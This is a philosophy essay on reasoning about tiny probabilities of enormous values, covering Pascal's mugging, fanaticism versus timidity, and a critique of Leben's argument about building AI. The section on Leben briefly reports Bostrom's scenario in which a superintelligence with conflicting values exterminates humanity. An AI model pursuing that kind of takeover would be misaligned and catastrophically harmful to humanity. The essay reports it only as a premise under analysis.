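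Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, continue the dialogue to test this reply. Their Pascal says that the probability of receiving x days of bliss is 1 in 10^6 × (x + 1,000). No single promise is then worth more than a millionth of a day. The mugger responds that if he promises x days, 2^x colleagues will silently promise the same. Pascal had assumed that the mugger would promise n days with probability 1/2^n. The number of colleagues cancels this out, so each possible promise now contributes

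n / (10^6 × (n + 1,000))

days to the expected value. This approaches a millionth of a day as n increases, and infinitely many such terms add up to infinity. Even if Pascal gives the story about the colleagues only one chance in 1,000 quadrillion, the total is still infinite.

Pascal can fix the sum by making his probabilities fall exponentially, but the mugger points out that Pascal's only reason for the new formula is that it lets him keep his wallet. Hiller and Hasan consider the mugging a deeper problem than the St. Petersburg game, partly because it could happen at any time. Any stranger might secretly have such powers, so a person could be tempted to hand over their wallet without being asked.

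### The leverage penalty

The economist Robin Hanson suggested a separate reason for the probability to fall as the stakes rise. Very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of N people, so someone picked at random from everyone who exists has only about a 1/N chance of being in that position. Yudkowsky calls this a leverage penalty. Without further evidence, the offer is worth roughly one life however large N is, because the N lives at stake are multiplied by a probability of about 1/N.

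The title of *Pascal's Muggle* refers to a person who applies the penalty too rigidly. A mugger offers to save a googolplex lives for five dollars, and the person refuses. The mugger then opens a fiery gap in the sky, which people in the next street can also see, but the person still refuses. Overcoming odds of a googolplex to one would take more than a googol bits of evidence, and no human brain could receive that much. So it would always be more likely that the person's neurons had misfired and produced the experience by chance.

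The same rule could lead someone to reject good physics. Yudkowsky imagines a colleague who finds simple equations that fit all the data on dark energy. The equations also imply that humanity's descendants could use dark energy to create a googolplex people. If so, people alive today would have enormous leverage, since they could prevent those descendants from existing. Someone who applied the penalty rigidly would have to reject the equations whatever astronomers observed.

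Bayesian updating makes this less serious than it seems. Suppose the prior probability is 1/N and the gap in the sky is a billion times more likely if the mugger is honest. The probability then rises to about a billion divided by N. That is still almost zero, but the expected benefit is now a billion lives, so the person should pay. The decision depends on the strength of the evidence rather than the size of the promise. This is sensible, though Yudkowsky was uneasy about someone handing over money while almost certain that it would achieve nothing.

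When the numbers are smaller, evidence can fully overcome the penalty. Yudkowsky uses 10^80 centuries of life as a very rough figure for what the reachable universe could support. The roughly 100 billion humans who have ever lived would then have a prior probability of about 10^−68 of being able to decide its future. Overcoming this takes about 226 bits of evidence, and a person's eyes send the brain about a million bits per second. Yudkowsky therefore argues that efforts to protect humanity's future need not be cases of Pascal's mugging.

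The leverage penalty alone doesn't make the expected value finite. If the probability of saving N people is exactly 1/N for every N, each possibility adds one life to the expected value, and the sum 1 + 1 + 1 + ... is infinite. Yudkowsky therefore combines the leverage penalty with the complexity penalty. Each hypothesis then contributes roughly its complexity weight, 2^−K, and the weights have a finite sum. The combined prior depends on the stakes as well as the description length. If it gives finite expectations and meets de Blanc's other assumptions, it must violate his second one, so no program could compute the required lower bounds on its probabilities.

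Counting people is a better reason for the 1/N rule than wanting to keep one's wallet. But it requires someone to reason as if they were chosen at random from everyone who exists, which is contentious. It also doesn't directly apply to Bostrom's mugging, in which Pascal gets all the extra days of life. To apply it there, one would have to count moments of life instead of people, and say that very few moments can determine what happens in 10^18 later days.

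Yudkowsky would respond to the gap in the sky by questioning the prior. Someone who gives an event a probability of 10^−100 and then sees strong evidence for it probably made a mistake in the original estimate. The mugger objects that a consistent reasoner should already allow for such a mistake, which would make the offer worth accepting before any miracle. Yudkowsky admits the inconsistency but argues that it is acceptable for a mind that cannot work out all the implications of its beliefs. He considered the whole proposal provisional and described the problem as still open.

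### Karnofsky's adjustment

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued that the usual calculation gives too much weight to wild guesses. His post, *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011), uses the website BeerAdvocate as an example. The site calculates a beer's score as if it had ten extra reviews of 3.66 stars, the average rating. A beer with one five-star review gets about 3.78, and a beer with a hundred gets about 4.88. Likewise, an estimate of how much good an action would do should move toward the value of a typical action, and further if the estimate is less reliable.

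Suppose that past experience gives a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, for the value of one's actions, with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. Someone then estimates that paying the mugger is worth x, but the estimate is so rough that its standard error is also x. If the error is normally distributed too, Bayes' rule gives an average of the two means, each weighted by 1 divided by its variance. The prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/x², so the adjusted value is

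(0 × 1 + x × 1/x²) / (1 + 1/x²) = x/(1 + x²)

An estimate of 1 becomes 0.5, an estimate of 10 becomes about 0.1 and an estimate of 100 becomes about 0.01, so beyond 1, larger claims are worth less. Karnofsky thought this matched common sense, because a threat to harm 100 people is less believable than a threat to harm one. By contrast, if someone decides there is a 99.99% chance that the estimate is worthless and so multiplies the estimate by 0.0001, the result still grows with the estimate, and a large enough promise will succeed.

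The calculation depends on the error growing as fast as the estimate. If the standard error stayed at 1, the adjusted value would be x/2, which grows without limit as x grows. The calculation also depends on the shape of the prior. A normal distribution puts the probability of a value more than 10 standard deviations above the mean at about 1 in 10^23, and more than 40 above it at about 1 in 10^349. This prior therefore makes vast benefits almost impossible even before taking the mugger's claim into account.

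Toby Ord agreed in a comment on the post that estimates need adjusting, but disagreed that a normal or log-normal distribution was right for the mugger's case. The choice of prior greatly affects the result. Under a heavy-tailed prior, such as the distribution in Wilkinson's Aquila game, the probability of extreme values falls slowly. The table applies the same calculation with that distribution as the prior and b set to 1.

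| Estimate (x), with standard error x | Multiplied by 0.0001 | Adjusted, normal prior | Adjusted, heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.01 | about 6 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 0.0001 | about 56 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.000001 | about 550 |

Under the heavy-tailed prior, the chance of a true value around x is proportional to 1/√x. An estimate this rough does little to rule out such values, so their contribution to the adjusted value is proportional to x × 1/√x, or √x, and the adjusted value grows without limit as x grows. More generally, suppose the prior is symmetric around zero and the chance of exceeding a large value v falls as 1/v^α. The adjusted value then rises with the claim if α is below 1, levels off if α is 1 and falls if α is above 1.

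Karnofsky replied that a normal or log-normal prior was a more reasonable approximation than Ord believed, and that most of his own arguments did not need one. The advice to give less weight to rough estimates holds without such a prior. But the claim that a larger promise is worth less than a smaller one depends on an assumption about how rare enormous effects are, and experience with ordinary actions gives little evidence about that.

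Correcting for errors in the probability instead of the value doesn't stop the mugger either. In *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*, a sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Russell (2022) imagines that half of all muggers have a 10^−16 chance of being honest and half have a 10^−20 chance, and that Pascal cannot tell them apart. Whatever he guesses, the true average is about 5 × 10^−17. Each mugger promises enough for an apparent return of 50% on a stake worth one day. If Pascal guesses 10^−16, the promise is 1.5 × 10^16 days, which is worth about 0.75 days, so he should refuse. If he guesses 10^−20, the promise is 1.5 × 10^20 days, which is worth about 7,500 days, so he should accept. He should therefore plan to trust the muggers who seem least honest. More realistic assumptions about his errors can justify a larger discount, but the discount is always finite, so he should still accept a large enough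 offer.

### Muggers who cancel out

One reply, which Hiller and Hasan defend, is that refusing may be just as likely as paying to bring a vast reward. This adapts the many-gods objection to Pascal's wager. Another being from the Seventh Dimension might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for keeping his wallet. For each remote possibility that favours paying, including the one the mugger describes, there is another that favours refusing. Pascal has no reason to think that either set of possibilities has the higher expected value, so he can ignore both.

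The cancellation applies only when the possibilities are symmetrical, so it isn't the same as ignoring all small probabilities. Hiller and Hasan think that drivers should count the slight chance that their emissions will do harm, because harm is more likely than benefit.

The possible rewards for paying and for refusing cancel out only if their probabilities are almost exactly equal. Suppose Pascal has a 10^−16 chance of receiving 10^18 happy days if he refuses. If paying makes that reward 1% more likely, the difference is worth one happy day, as much as his wallet. If the reward is a googolplex days, the two probabilities must agree to about a googol decimal places. Yudkowsky thinks there is no reason to expect this. Even if both possibilities were equally likely beforehand, the mugger has said that he will help people who pay, and that statement is unlikely to be exactly as probable under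 both hypotheses.

Hiller and Hasan reply that the mugger's words may be evidence against him, because someone with unlimited powers would hardly need a wallet. This is a good reason to doubt his honesty, but it doesn't make the possible gains from paying and refusing cancel out. If paying makes the reward even slightly less likely, an agent with unbounded utility should refuse even when handing over the wallet would save a life, so tiny differences in the probability of fantastic outcomes still decide what the agent should do. The gains cancel out only if paying and refusing are equally likely to bring the reward, and having no idea which is more likely is different from knowing that they are equally likely.

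The reply is even weaker when the vast stakes depend on ordinary causes. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (2021), the philosopher Dylan Balfour replaces the magician with a stranger in a pub who wants a free pint and appeals to plausible facts about humanity's long-term future. Everyday actions have a tiny chance of affecting that future, and the chances of helping and harming it need not be equal. Hiller and Hasan believe that at least some of these risks cancel out, but they leave the argument for another occasion.

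## Why every rule for tiny chances of huge values has a cost

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show that any rule for ranking gambles must have at least one of three unattractive features. They don't assume that people multiply values by probabilities, so their result also applies to rules that combine the two in other ways.

### The devil's trades

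Beckstead and Thomas imagine a dying person who is given a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for one that gives a 99.9% chance of ten years, which seems an excellent trade. He then keeps offering new swaps, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades accepted | Years of life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
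| 1 | 10 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 10^10 | about 99% |
| 693 | 10^693 | about 50% |
| 10,000 | 10^10,000 | about 0.0045% |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 |

Someone who accepts all 50,000 trades has given up a certain year of life and will almost certainly die that night. Each ticket seems better than the one before, but the last seems much worse than the first. There are three ways to respond:

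1. Accept that the last ticket is better than the first. This is fanaticism, which Beckstead and Thomas call recklessness.
2. Refuse one of the trades, however much the devil increases the prize. Beckstead and Thomas call this timidity.
3. Deny that betterness is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

There is no fourth response, because if timidity is false, then for every ticket there is a better one with a slightly lower probability. A finite chain of these tickets leads from certainty down to any probability above zero, and by transitivity the last ticket is better than the first. The argument works however small a drop counts as "slightly lower".

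Expected value with unbounded utility is fanatical, while bounded utility and tail discounting are timid. Buchak's risk weighting is fanatical unless it also bounds utility or ignores small probabilities, because a large enough prize makes up for the reduced weight on its probability.

### Preferences that go in a circle

Giving up transitivity lets someone keep all the intuitive judgments about the tickets. The philosopher Larry Temkin has written the best-known discussion of this option. But a person who acts on these preferences is vulnerable to a money pump. Suppose they accept all 50,000 trades and then pay the devil a dollar to swap the last ticket for the first, which they prefer. They now have their original ticket and one dollar less. They are willing to repeat the cycle, so the devil can keep trading with them until they run out of dollars.

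A person who sees this coming could refuse to start. But foresight doesn't help if the devil lays all 50,001 tickets on a table and asks them to take one. Whichever ticket they choose, they will think another is better. Beckstead and Thomas are not inclined to give up transitivity, though they say the problems with fanaticism and timidity are a fair reason to take doing so more seriously.

### Refusing a much larger prize

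Timidity allows a person to stop trading at a sensible point. Suppose that x more years of life are worth 100 − 100/(x + 1) units to the dying person, so no number of years is worth 100 units. They accept the first three trades, which give them a 99.7% chance of 1,000 years. They refuse the fourth, a 99.6% chance of 10,000 years, and would still refuse if the prize were a trillion years. This is because, using unrounded probabilities, the ticket they hold is worth 99.6007 units, and no ticket with the fourth ticket's probability can be worth more than 99.6006.

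This seems defensible for someone who thinks 1,000 years is nearly as much as they could want. But the same scale leads to strange choices when the odds are even. Suppose a coin flip gives 10 billion years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. A second flip gives 10^80 years on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. The additional years are worth only about 10^−8 units. If a second of misery is as bad as a second of happiness is good, the extra second outweighs the additional years by a factor of about 300. The person therefore chooses the first flip, giving up an even chance of 10^70 times as much life to avoid an even chance of one more second of misery.

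Tail discounting avoids this result because both outcomes are likely enough to count. But it does badly near its threshold, where it implies that creating 10^80 happy lives with a probability just below the threshold is no better than creating one happy life with a probability just above it.

Timidity is harder to accept when other people's lives are at stake. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of triggering a mechanism that saves 1,000 people. An engineer offers to make the mechanism save 10,000 people, but with a 1% chance that it fails and saves only 999. This is clearly an improvement. The engineer can keep making similar changes, each of which multiplies the number saved by ten if the mechanism works and reduces it by one if the mechanism fails. After 1,000 changes, there is a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 people, and a failure saves nobody. Someone who is timid about these probabilities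 prefers the original 10% chance of saving 1,000. They must therefore reject one of the changes, even though it would save ten times as many people if the mechanism works and at most one fewer in a failure that has a 0.1% chance of happening.

Timid rules don't eliminate long shots either. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians are almost certain that past generations also lived well. If value has a ceiling and the world is already close to it, a policy that benefits everyone alive adds almost nothing. It may be better to choose a policy that helps a few people only if an unlikely conspiracy theory about a terrible past is true. If the theory is true, the world is far from the ceiling, so helping a few people adds more. A 0.001% threshold rules out a 0.001% chance of a vast benefit but allows a 0.0011% chance, which is hardly less of a gamble.

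The argument also applies to losses. Someone whose utility has a floor will sometimes prefer a slightly smaller risk of arbitrarily great suffering to a slightly greater risk of much less suffering. Beckstead and Thomas find this even less plausible than timidity about gains, because additional years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

### Arguments for fanaticism

Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* argues that it is better to accept fanaticism than any of the alternatives. Harris's *Summary* of the paper illustrates fanaticism with a choice between two charities for a £1,500 donation. One distributes mosquito nets and will probably save a life with the money. The other hopes to simulate brains on computers so that valuable life could continue indefinitely, but this is probably physically impossible. A fanatic should choose the second if the possible benefit is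 large enough.

One argument for fanaticism is that events nobody can influence should make no difference to a choice. Suppose a rescuer can save one person for certain or take a 10% chance of saving 11. The number of people in a distant galaxy depends on the same random draw as the risky rescue. If that rescue would succeed, nobody lives there. Otherwise the number is equally likely to be any whole number from 1 to 10, so each has a 9% probability. The total number of people is then as follows:

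| Total number of people | 1 | Each number from 2 to 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save one for certain | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Take the chance of saving 11 | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The risky rescue stochastically dominates the safe one, so it gives the better overall prospect. If the distant galaxy is irrelevant, the risky rescue must also be better when considered alone. The same construction works for any probability, so it makes a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion and one people better than saving one person for certain, which is fanaticism. In *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, Russell (2021) derives this result from Simple Separability, a principle that lets people ignore unaffected events when every gamble has finitely many outcomes.

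Wilkinson's preferred argument concerns the ancient Indus Valley, where historians are very unsure how many people lived and how well. Suppose the chance that the best estimate of those lives' total value is off by more than a given amount halves each time that amount grows by a million lives' worth of value. If a person adds this uncertain value to the outcomes of both options, a one-in-a-million chance of saving 1.8 million people stochastically dominates saving one person for certain. If the past were more uncertain, even less likely rescues could dominate.

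Suppose someone thinks this chance is no better than saving one person, and that the value of past people's lives makes no difference once it is known. They must take the chance while that value is uncertain. But they know that learning the exact value from archaeologists, whatever it was, would stop them thinking the chance was better. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

### Where the arguments for fanaticism fail

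Russell objects that fanatics have the same problem. Wilkinson's argument relies on the principle that one option isn't better than another if, whatever one learned, it would not be better. Fanaticism allows gambles that, like Lin's ticket, are better than each of their own prizes. Suppose two such gambles are independent and one pays slightly more. The one that pays more is better, but whatever prize it turns out to pay, that prize is no better than playing the other gamble, which violates the principle. Fanaticism is therefore inconsistent with a premise of the argument for it, so the argument can't succeed as it stands.

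Russell also finds a contradiction in the general principle that unaffected events are irrelevant. In the example, W is the St. Petersburg game with happy lives as prizes. An extra coin toss, which doesn't affect W, determines the prizes in two other games, X and Y.

| First heads in W on toss n | Extra coin lands heads | Extra coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| W | 2^n | 2^n |
| X | 1 | 2 × 2^n − 1 |
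| Y | 2 × 2^n − 1 | 1 |
| X and Y together | 2 × 2^n | 2 × 2^n |
| Two copies of W | 2 × 2^n | 2 × 2^n |

X has a 1/2 chance of creating one life, a 1/4 chance of creating three, a 1/8 chance of creating seven, and so on. W has the same chances of creating two, four and eight lives, so W is better than X and, by the same reasoning, better than Y. If distant events are irrelevant, replacing X with W here and replacing Y with W in another galaxy are both improvements. But the two replacements together leave the total number of lives unchanged in every case.

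The contradiction disappears if the principle applies only to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and this restricted version still supports fanaticism. Russell leaves open whether the restricted version is true. The restriction needs a justification beyond avoiding the contradiction, because the idea that distant events don't matter seems equally convincing whether a gamble has finitely or infinitely many outcomes. Keeping the general principle and supposing that each galaxy's value has its own limit also avoids the contradiction, but then fanaticism is false.

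Wilkinson's argument can also be repaired. Russell proves that if a past whose value is known makes no difference to how options rank, some other plausible principles imply fanaticism about gains, losses or both. Limiting the value of gains doesn't rule out fanaticism about losses. Suppose n happy lives have a utility of −1/2^n, which never rises above zero. Adding a fixed number of past lives only rescales the utilities, so it never changes a ranking. If the same formula covers unhappy lives, counted as negative n, ten of them have a utility of −2^10, or −1,024, and 30 have a utility of about −1.07 billion. A one-in-a-million chance of 30 unhappy lives is then worse than a certainty of ten. In a later reply, *Egyptology and Fanaticism*, Wilkinson argues that the premises of this kind of argument can survive Russell's and Goodsell's objections.

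### Infinite goods and uncertain theories

Fanaticism also leads to Pascal's wager, even for someone who began with only finite values. If a one-in-a-trillion chance of some finite good is better than a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite good must be better too. Any chance of an infinite good is therefore better than any finite outcome. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a civilization that could build an extremely good but finite utopia. Its scientists are almost certain that infinite value is impossible, and they are right. If they were fanatics, they would probably still spend nearly everything looking for it, and continue even as each failure made success less likely.

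This might not change many everyday decisions, because helping humanity survive and flourish may be the best way to pursue both finite and infinite goods. But it would change the reasons for those decisions. For example, the main reason to avoid smoking would be the chance of living until someone discovers how to provide infinite value, and the suffering caused by lung cancer would be a minor consideration.

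People who reject fanaticism may be led back to it if they are unsure which moral theory is right. One popular approach treats this like any other uncertainty and maximizes expected utility. If they also accept every ranking shared by all the theories they take seriously, their utility must be a weighted sum of those theories' utilities. If even one of those utilities is unbounded, the sum is normally unbounded too, however small that theory's weight. Beckstead and Thomas think this could count against the approach. Someone could avoid the problem by following the theory they consider most likely.

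### When every part of a gamble is good and every part is bad

Unbounded utility causes a sharper conflict if both gains and losses are unlimited. In *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave a short proof that doesn't require a formula for expected utility (Christiano 2022). The proof applies, for example, to a gamble in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads.

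| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | 1/32 |
| Units won or lost | 1 | −3 | 9 | −27 | 81 |

Suppose the player learns only that the first heads came on toss 1 or 2. They have a 2/3 chance of winning 1 unit and a 1/3 chance of losing 3. If they learn instead that it came on toss 3 or 4, they have a 2/3 chance of winning 9 and a 1/3 chance of losing 27. Both prospects are worse than nothing, and the same is true for every later pair of tosses, so the whole gamble seems to be worse than nothing.

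But the tosses can also be grouped with toss 1 alone, then 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and so on. Heads on toss 1 wins 1 unit. If the first heads comes on toss 2 or 3, the player has a 2/3 chance of losing 3 units and a 1/3 chance of winning 9, for an average gain of 1. For tosses 4 and 5, the average gain is 9. Every part is now better than nothing, so the whole gamble seems better than nothing. Someone who values outcomes this way must reject either the principle that a gamble is bad if all its parts are bad or the matching principle for good parts.

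Commenters on Christiano's post suggested excluding gambles like this one and allowing unbounded utilities only when extreme outcomes are improbable enough, as Wakker's system does. Christiano replied that his actual beliefs about the number of happy people already seem to have the same problem as the St. Petersburg game. If so, the rule would exclude ordinary decisions too. He considers bounded utility by far the easiest solution, but he doubts that people can simply choose not to care about extreme outcomes. He suggests that people who do care without limit stop using probabilities to represent uncertainty.

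This is a good reason to doubt that unbounded expected utility can be a complete theory. But the argument doesn't help someone choose between two actual rescues, where the raffle example still makes a ceiling look wrong.

### Tarsney's limit on expected value

*Exceeding Expectations*, by the philosopher Christian Tarsney, proposes a rule that agrees with expected value for ordinary risks but doesn't require people to accept extreme long shots. People must avoid stochastically dominated options but may choose any other. Uncertainty about the rest of the world makes many more options dominated, so the rule is less weak than it first seems. In the Indus Valley example, the rule gives the following results for someone who could instead save one person for certain.

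| Chance of success | Lives needed under expected value | Lives needed for stochastic dominance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | more than 1,000 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | more than 100,000 | about 103,600 |
| 1 in 1 million | more than 1 million | about 1.7 million |
| 1 in 2 million | more than 2 million | no number is enough |

The cut-off is about 1 in 1.4 million. Unlike the thresholds Buffon and Monton proposed, it follows from how uncertain the person is about the background, so nobody has to choose it. This explains why expected value can be a good guide to everyday risks without being a good guide to every risk.

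The drawback is that the cut-off depends on matters that seem irrelevant. If the value of the ancient lives were twice as uncertain, the cut-off would be half as high, and a person might have to take a long shot that was previously optional. Also, as Russell points out, the rule doesn't rank an extreme long shot below the cut-off as better or worse than the safe option. It therefore doesn't require fanaticism, but it still allows a person to give up a certain rescue for a one-in-a-trillion chance of a vast one.

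## Extinction by AI treated as an infinite loss

If an outcome is infinitely bad, any chance of it outweighs every finite benefit. Pascal reasoned this way about the infinite good of salvation, and the philosopher Derek Leben applies the same reasoning to human extinction in his magazine article *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* (*Philosophy Now*, 2020). Leben first sets out an argument against building advanced AI, then adds a consideration that he thinks reverses its conclusion.

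### Leben's two steps

Leben begins with a lawsuit. In 2008 the German chemist Otto Rössler tried to stop the physics laboratory CERN from switching on the Large Hadron Collider, because it might create a miniature black hole and destroy the Earth. Most physicists thought this extremely unlikely, but none of them called it impossible. If any chance of an infinite loss outweighs all finite benefits, CERN should have left the machine off. Leben avoids this by adding a plausibility threshold, so that a risk counts only if it is likely enough. The argument against AI is then:

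1. If an event has a plausible chance of causing an infinite loss, that risk outweighs any finite expected benefit.
2. The destruction of humanity by AI would be an infinite loss.
3. There is a plausible chance that AI will destroy humanity.

It follows that the risks of AI outweigh its benefits. For the second premise, Leben says that extinction would destroy everything people know and care about, and would "perhaps" be an infinite loss. For the third, he relies on Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom argues that a very powerful AI could have any of a wide variety of values, so its values will probably conflict with human values at some point, and the AI's easiest way to end the conflict would be to exterminate humanity.

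Leben finds all three premises extremely credible, but he thinks the argument omits the chance that humanity dies out because it did not build AI. In Isaac Asimov's story "The Last Question", AI helps people spread across the universe, and Leben asks whether humanity could survive the threats it faces without such help. Nobody knows, but he puts the chance of extinction for lack of AI well above the threshold. He concludes that the two infinite losses cancel out, leaving only finite considerations, and that building AI is the better choice because it might end poverty, disease, boredom and war. Hájek and Jackson report only the first step of this reasoning, which makes Leben look like an opponent of AI research.

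The second step resembles an objection to strict versions of the precautionary principle, the idea that people should avoid any action that might cause serious harm. *Precautions & nature* argues that such a principle forbids the steps it requires, because regulation always creates risks too. Leben himself compares the step to the political scientist Kenneth Waltz's claim that nuclear weapons have kept the peace between large states since 1945. Leben does not defend that claim, but he thinks anyone who opposes a dangerous technology has to consider what might happen without it. He is right, and this is a real gap in the argument against AI, but it doesn't follow that the two risks cancel out.

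### Why the losses do not cancel

Suppose there is a 5% chance of extinction if people build AI and a 4% chance if they don't. If humanity survives, AI brings 1,000 units of benefit, and going without it brings none. With extinction valued at minus infinity, the expected values are:

Build: (0.05 × −∞) + (0.95 × 1,000) = −∞

Don't build: (0.04 × −∞) + (0.96 × 0) = −∞

The options tie whether or not AI brings benefits, because adding a finite benefit to minus infinity still gives minus infinity. Leben could cancel the losses only by subtracting one infinity from the other, which is undefined.

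Colyvan's relative expectation, which compares the options case by case, does not help either. If an asteroid would kill everyone whether or not people built AI, the losses cancel and don't affect the choice. But Leben's two catastrophes happen in different circumstances, one only if people build AI and the other only if they don't. Building AI is therefore infinitely worse in some cases and infinitely better in others, so the expected difference is undefined.

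Leben counts only finite gains from AI, although Asimov's story suggests an infinite one. In the story, the last unanswered question is whether civilization can overcome the heat death of the universe. If AI made that possible, and each further century added as much value as the last, the total gain would be infinite. Building AI would then have some chance of an infinite gain and some chance of an infinite loss, so its expected value would be undefined.

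The hyperreal numbers, which include many different infinite values, do give a ranking. If extinction is worth −ω, building AI is worth −0.05ω + 950 and not building it is worth −0.04ω. Not building it is better by 0.01ω − 950, which is still infinite. A lexical rule, which compares the chances of extinction first and considers finite benefits only if those chances are exactly equal, gives the same answer. If the chances were 4.0000001% with AI and 4% without it, a permanent end to poverty and disease would not affect the ranking. Leben says only that both chances are plausible, not that they are equal.

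| Value of extinction | Build AI (5% risk) | Don't build AI (4% risk) | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | tie |
| −∞, with some chance of +∞ from AI | undefined | −∞ | no ranking |
| −ω | −0.05ω + 950 | −0.04ω | don't build |
| −1,000,000 | −49,050 | −40,000 | don't build |
| −10,000 | 450 | −400 | build |

In the last two rows, extinction is a finite loss, and the answer depends on both the risks and the benefits. Building AI is better only if that loss is less than 95,000 units.

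Even exactly equal chances might not be enough to support Leben's conclusion. Lehmann proposes a theory of infinite utilities in which any difference that is infinitesimal compared with the total doesn't matter. He thinks a rational person could be indifferent between two lotteries with the same chance of a week in Hawaii, even if one also offers a free magazine as a consolation prize. If survival is infinitely valuable, a person who reasons this way could ignore an end to disease, just as they could ignore the magazine.

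Leben also considers only two options, creating AI and not creating it. People could instead build it later, when they understand it better. If the dangers that only AI can prevent are thousands of years away, waiting a few decades would hardly increase the risk from them and might make AI much safer.

### Just above and just below the threshold

Leben does not say where the plausibility threshold lies. Suppose it is 0.1%, and consider only the risk from building AI. People should then ignore a 0.0999% chance of extinction and build AI for its benefits, but a 0.1001% chance makes building it infinitely bad. The two risks differ by two in a million, much too little for anyone to detect in a forecast about AI. Buffon's threshold for ignoring small probabilities also causes a sudden jump, but the jump is finite when the prizes are finite.

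The threshold also distorts the value of safety work. Cutting the risk of extinction from 50% to 1% would count as worthless, because the expected value would be minus infinity before and after, while cutting it from 0.1001% to 0.0999% would count as infinitely valuable. Ranking the options by their chance of extinction would correct this, but then finite benefits would again almost never count.

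Whether a risk passes the threshold depends on how one groups the possibilities, as in the St. Petersburg game. The risk of dying out for lack of AI combines the risks from asteroids, pandemics, volcanic eruptions and other dangers. Each might be too small to count on its own even if their total is well above 0.1%.

### Objections inherited from Pascal

Leben lists four objections to Pascal's wager: people cannot make themselves believe something, believing for the sake of a reward is morally dubious, infinite utility may be meaningless, and there are many possible gods. He calls each objection "extremely effective" but says the debate about them is not relevant to his discussion. The first two are about belief and do not apply to building AI. The other two apply to any argument with infinite stakes, as does a further objection about mixed strategies, which leave the choice partly to chance.

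The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* attributes that objection to Antony Duff and Alan Hájek. Someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God has infinite expected utility, because half of infinity is infinite. So does someone who ignores the question and goes out for a hamburger, since they might still end up believing. The wager therefore gives them no reason to choose belief instead.

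The objection also works against the first of Leben's two steps. If a ban on advanced AI has a 1% chance of failing, and failure could lead to extinction, the ban has an expected value of minus infinity, the same as having no ban. The argument can support a ban only if the ban is certain to work or brings the risk below the plausibility threshold.

Bradley Monton defended Pascal by pointing out that someone who tosses a coin to decide whether to wager for God can toss it again. If the coin comes up against wagering, they are back where they started and have the same reason to toss it, so sooner or later they will wager. Repetition works against a ban on AI, because a ban with a 1% chance of failing every year will almost certainly fail in the end. Robertson showed in reply to Monton that repeated chances need not add up to certainty. If the chance of failure is 1/4 in the first year, 1/9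 in the second, 1/16 in the third and so on, the ban has an even chance of lasting forever. If the loss is infinite, however, a ban with an even chance of lasting is worth no more than one that is bound to fail.

The philosopher George Schlesinger proposed a simple repair for the wager, which is to choose the option most likely to bring the infinite reward when several options have infinite expected value. The corresponding rule for losses is to choose the option least likely to bring the infinite loss, which makes a reliable ban better than an unreliable one. The rule is sensible, but it defeats Leben's second step, because probabilities break the tie that he wanted finite benefits to break.

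Denis Diderot stated the many-gods objection in 1746 when he wrote that an imam "could reason just as well this way". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager* add that any other source of infinite reward could be a rival to God, even a machine that supplied endless pleasure. Another possible rival is Michael Martin's "perverse master", a god who punishes people for wagering on him.

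For AI, the rivals are other technologies that might end humanity. The philosopher Anthony Kenny suggested in 1985 that nuclear war has a utility of minus infinity. An earlier argument was that recombinant DNA research should be totally banned if there was even the smallest possibility that it would create an unstoppable killer bacterium. Someone who accepts all these arguments must oppose nuclear weapons, genetic research and AI, even though any of them might prevent another catastrophe. The closest thing to a perverse master is a ban that backfires, perhaps by leaving AI to less careful developers.

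Some of Pascal's defenders dismiss invented gods because no tradition supports them, or because a perfect God is a simpler hypothesis. Leben's threshold has a similar purpose. It might exclude Rössler's black hole, but it probably can't exclude nuclear war or an engineered pandemic without also excluding AI. Pascal thought reason could decide nothing about God's existence, but people can gather evidence about how dangerous a technology such as AI is, and compare the risks of building it with the risks of doing without it.

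### Whether the loss is infinite

Leben supports the second premise by arguing that extinction would destroy everything people care about. That would be a total loss but not necessarily an infinite one, because if everything people care about has a finite value, losing all of it is a finite loss.

Some people believe that every human life has infinite value, which would make extinction infinitely bad. But a single death would then be infinitely bad too, and under the ordinary arithmetic of infinity, the deaths of eight billion people would be no worse than the death of one. The benefits of AI would also be infinite, because a cure for a fatal disease would save lives of infinite value.

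A better argument appeals to the people who could live in the future. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) estimates how many there could be. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10^13 stars. With advanced technology, each star might power 10^42 computer operations per second, and simulating a human brain takes about 10^17 operations per second. On these assumptions, each century of delay in settling the supercluster loses about 10^38 potential lives, or 10^29 per second. A more cautious estimate assumes 10 billion biological humans around each star and still gives a loss of more than 10 trillion potential lives per second.

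Bostrom argues that safety matters far more than speed, though these numbers might seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Realistic delays last for years or decades, which is very little of the billions of years that galaxies last. If the future is worth the same amount every year for a billion years, adding one percentage point of extinction risk reduces its expected value by as much as a delay of 10 million years. A ten-year pause in AI development would then be worthwhile if it reduced the risk by more than one in 100 million.

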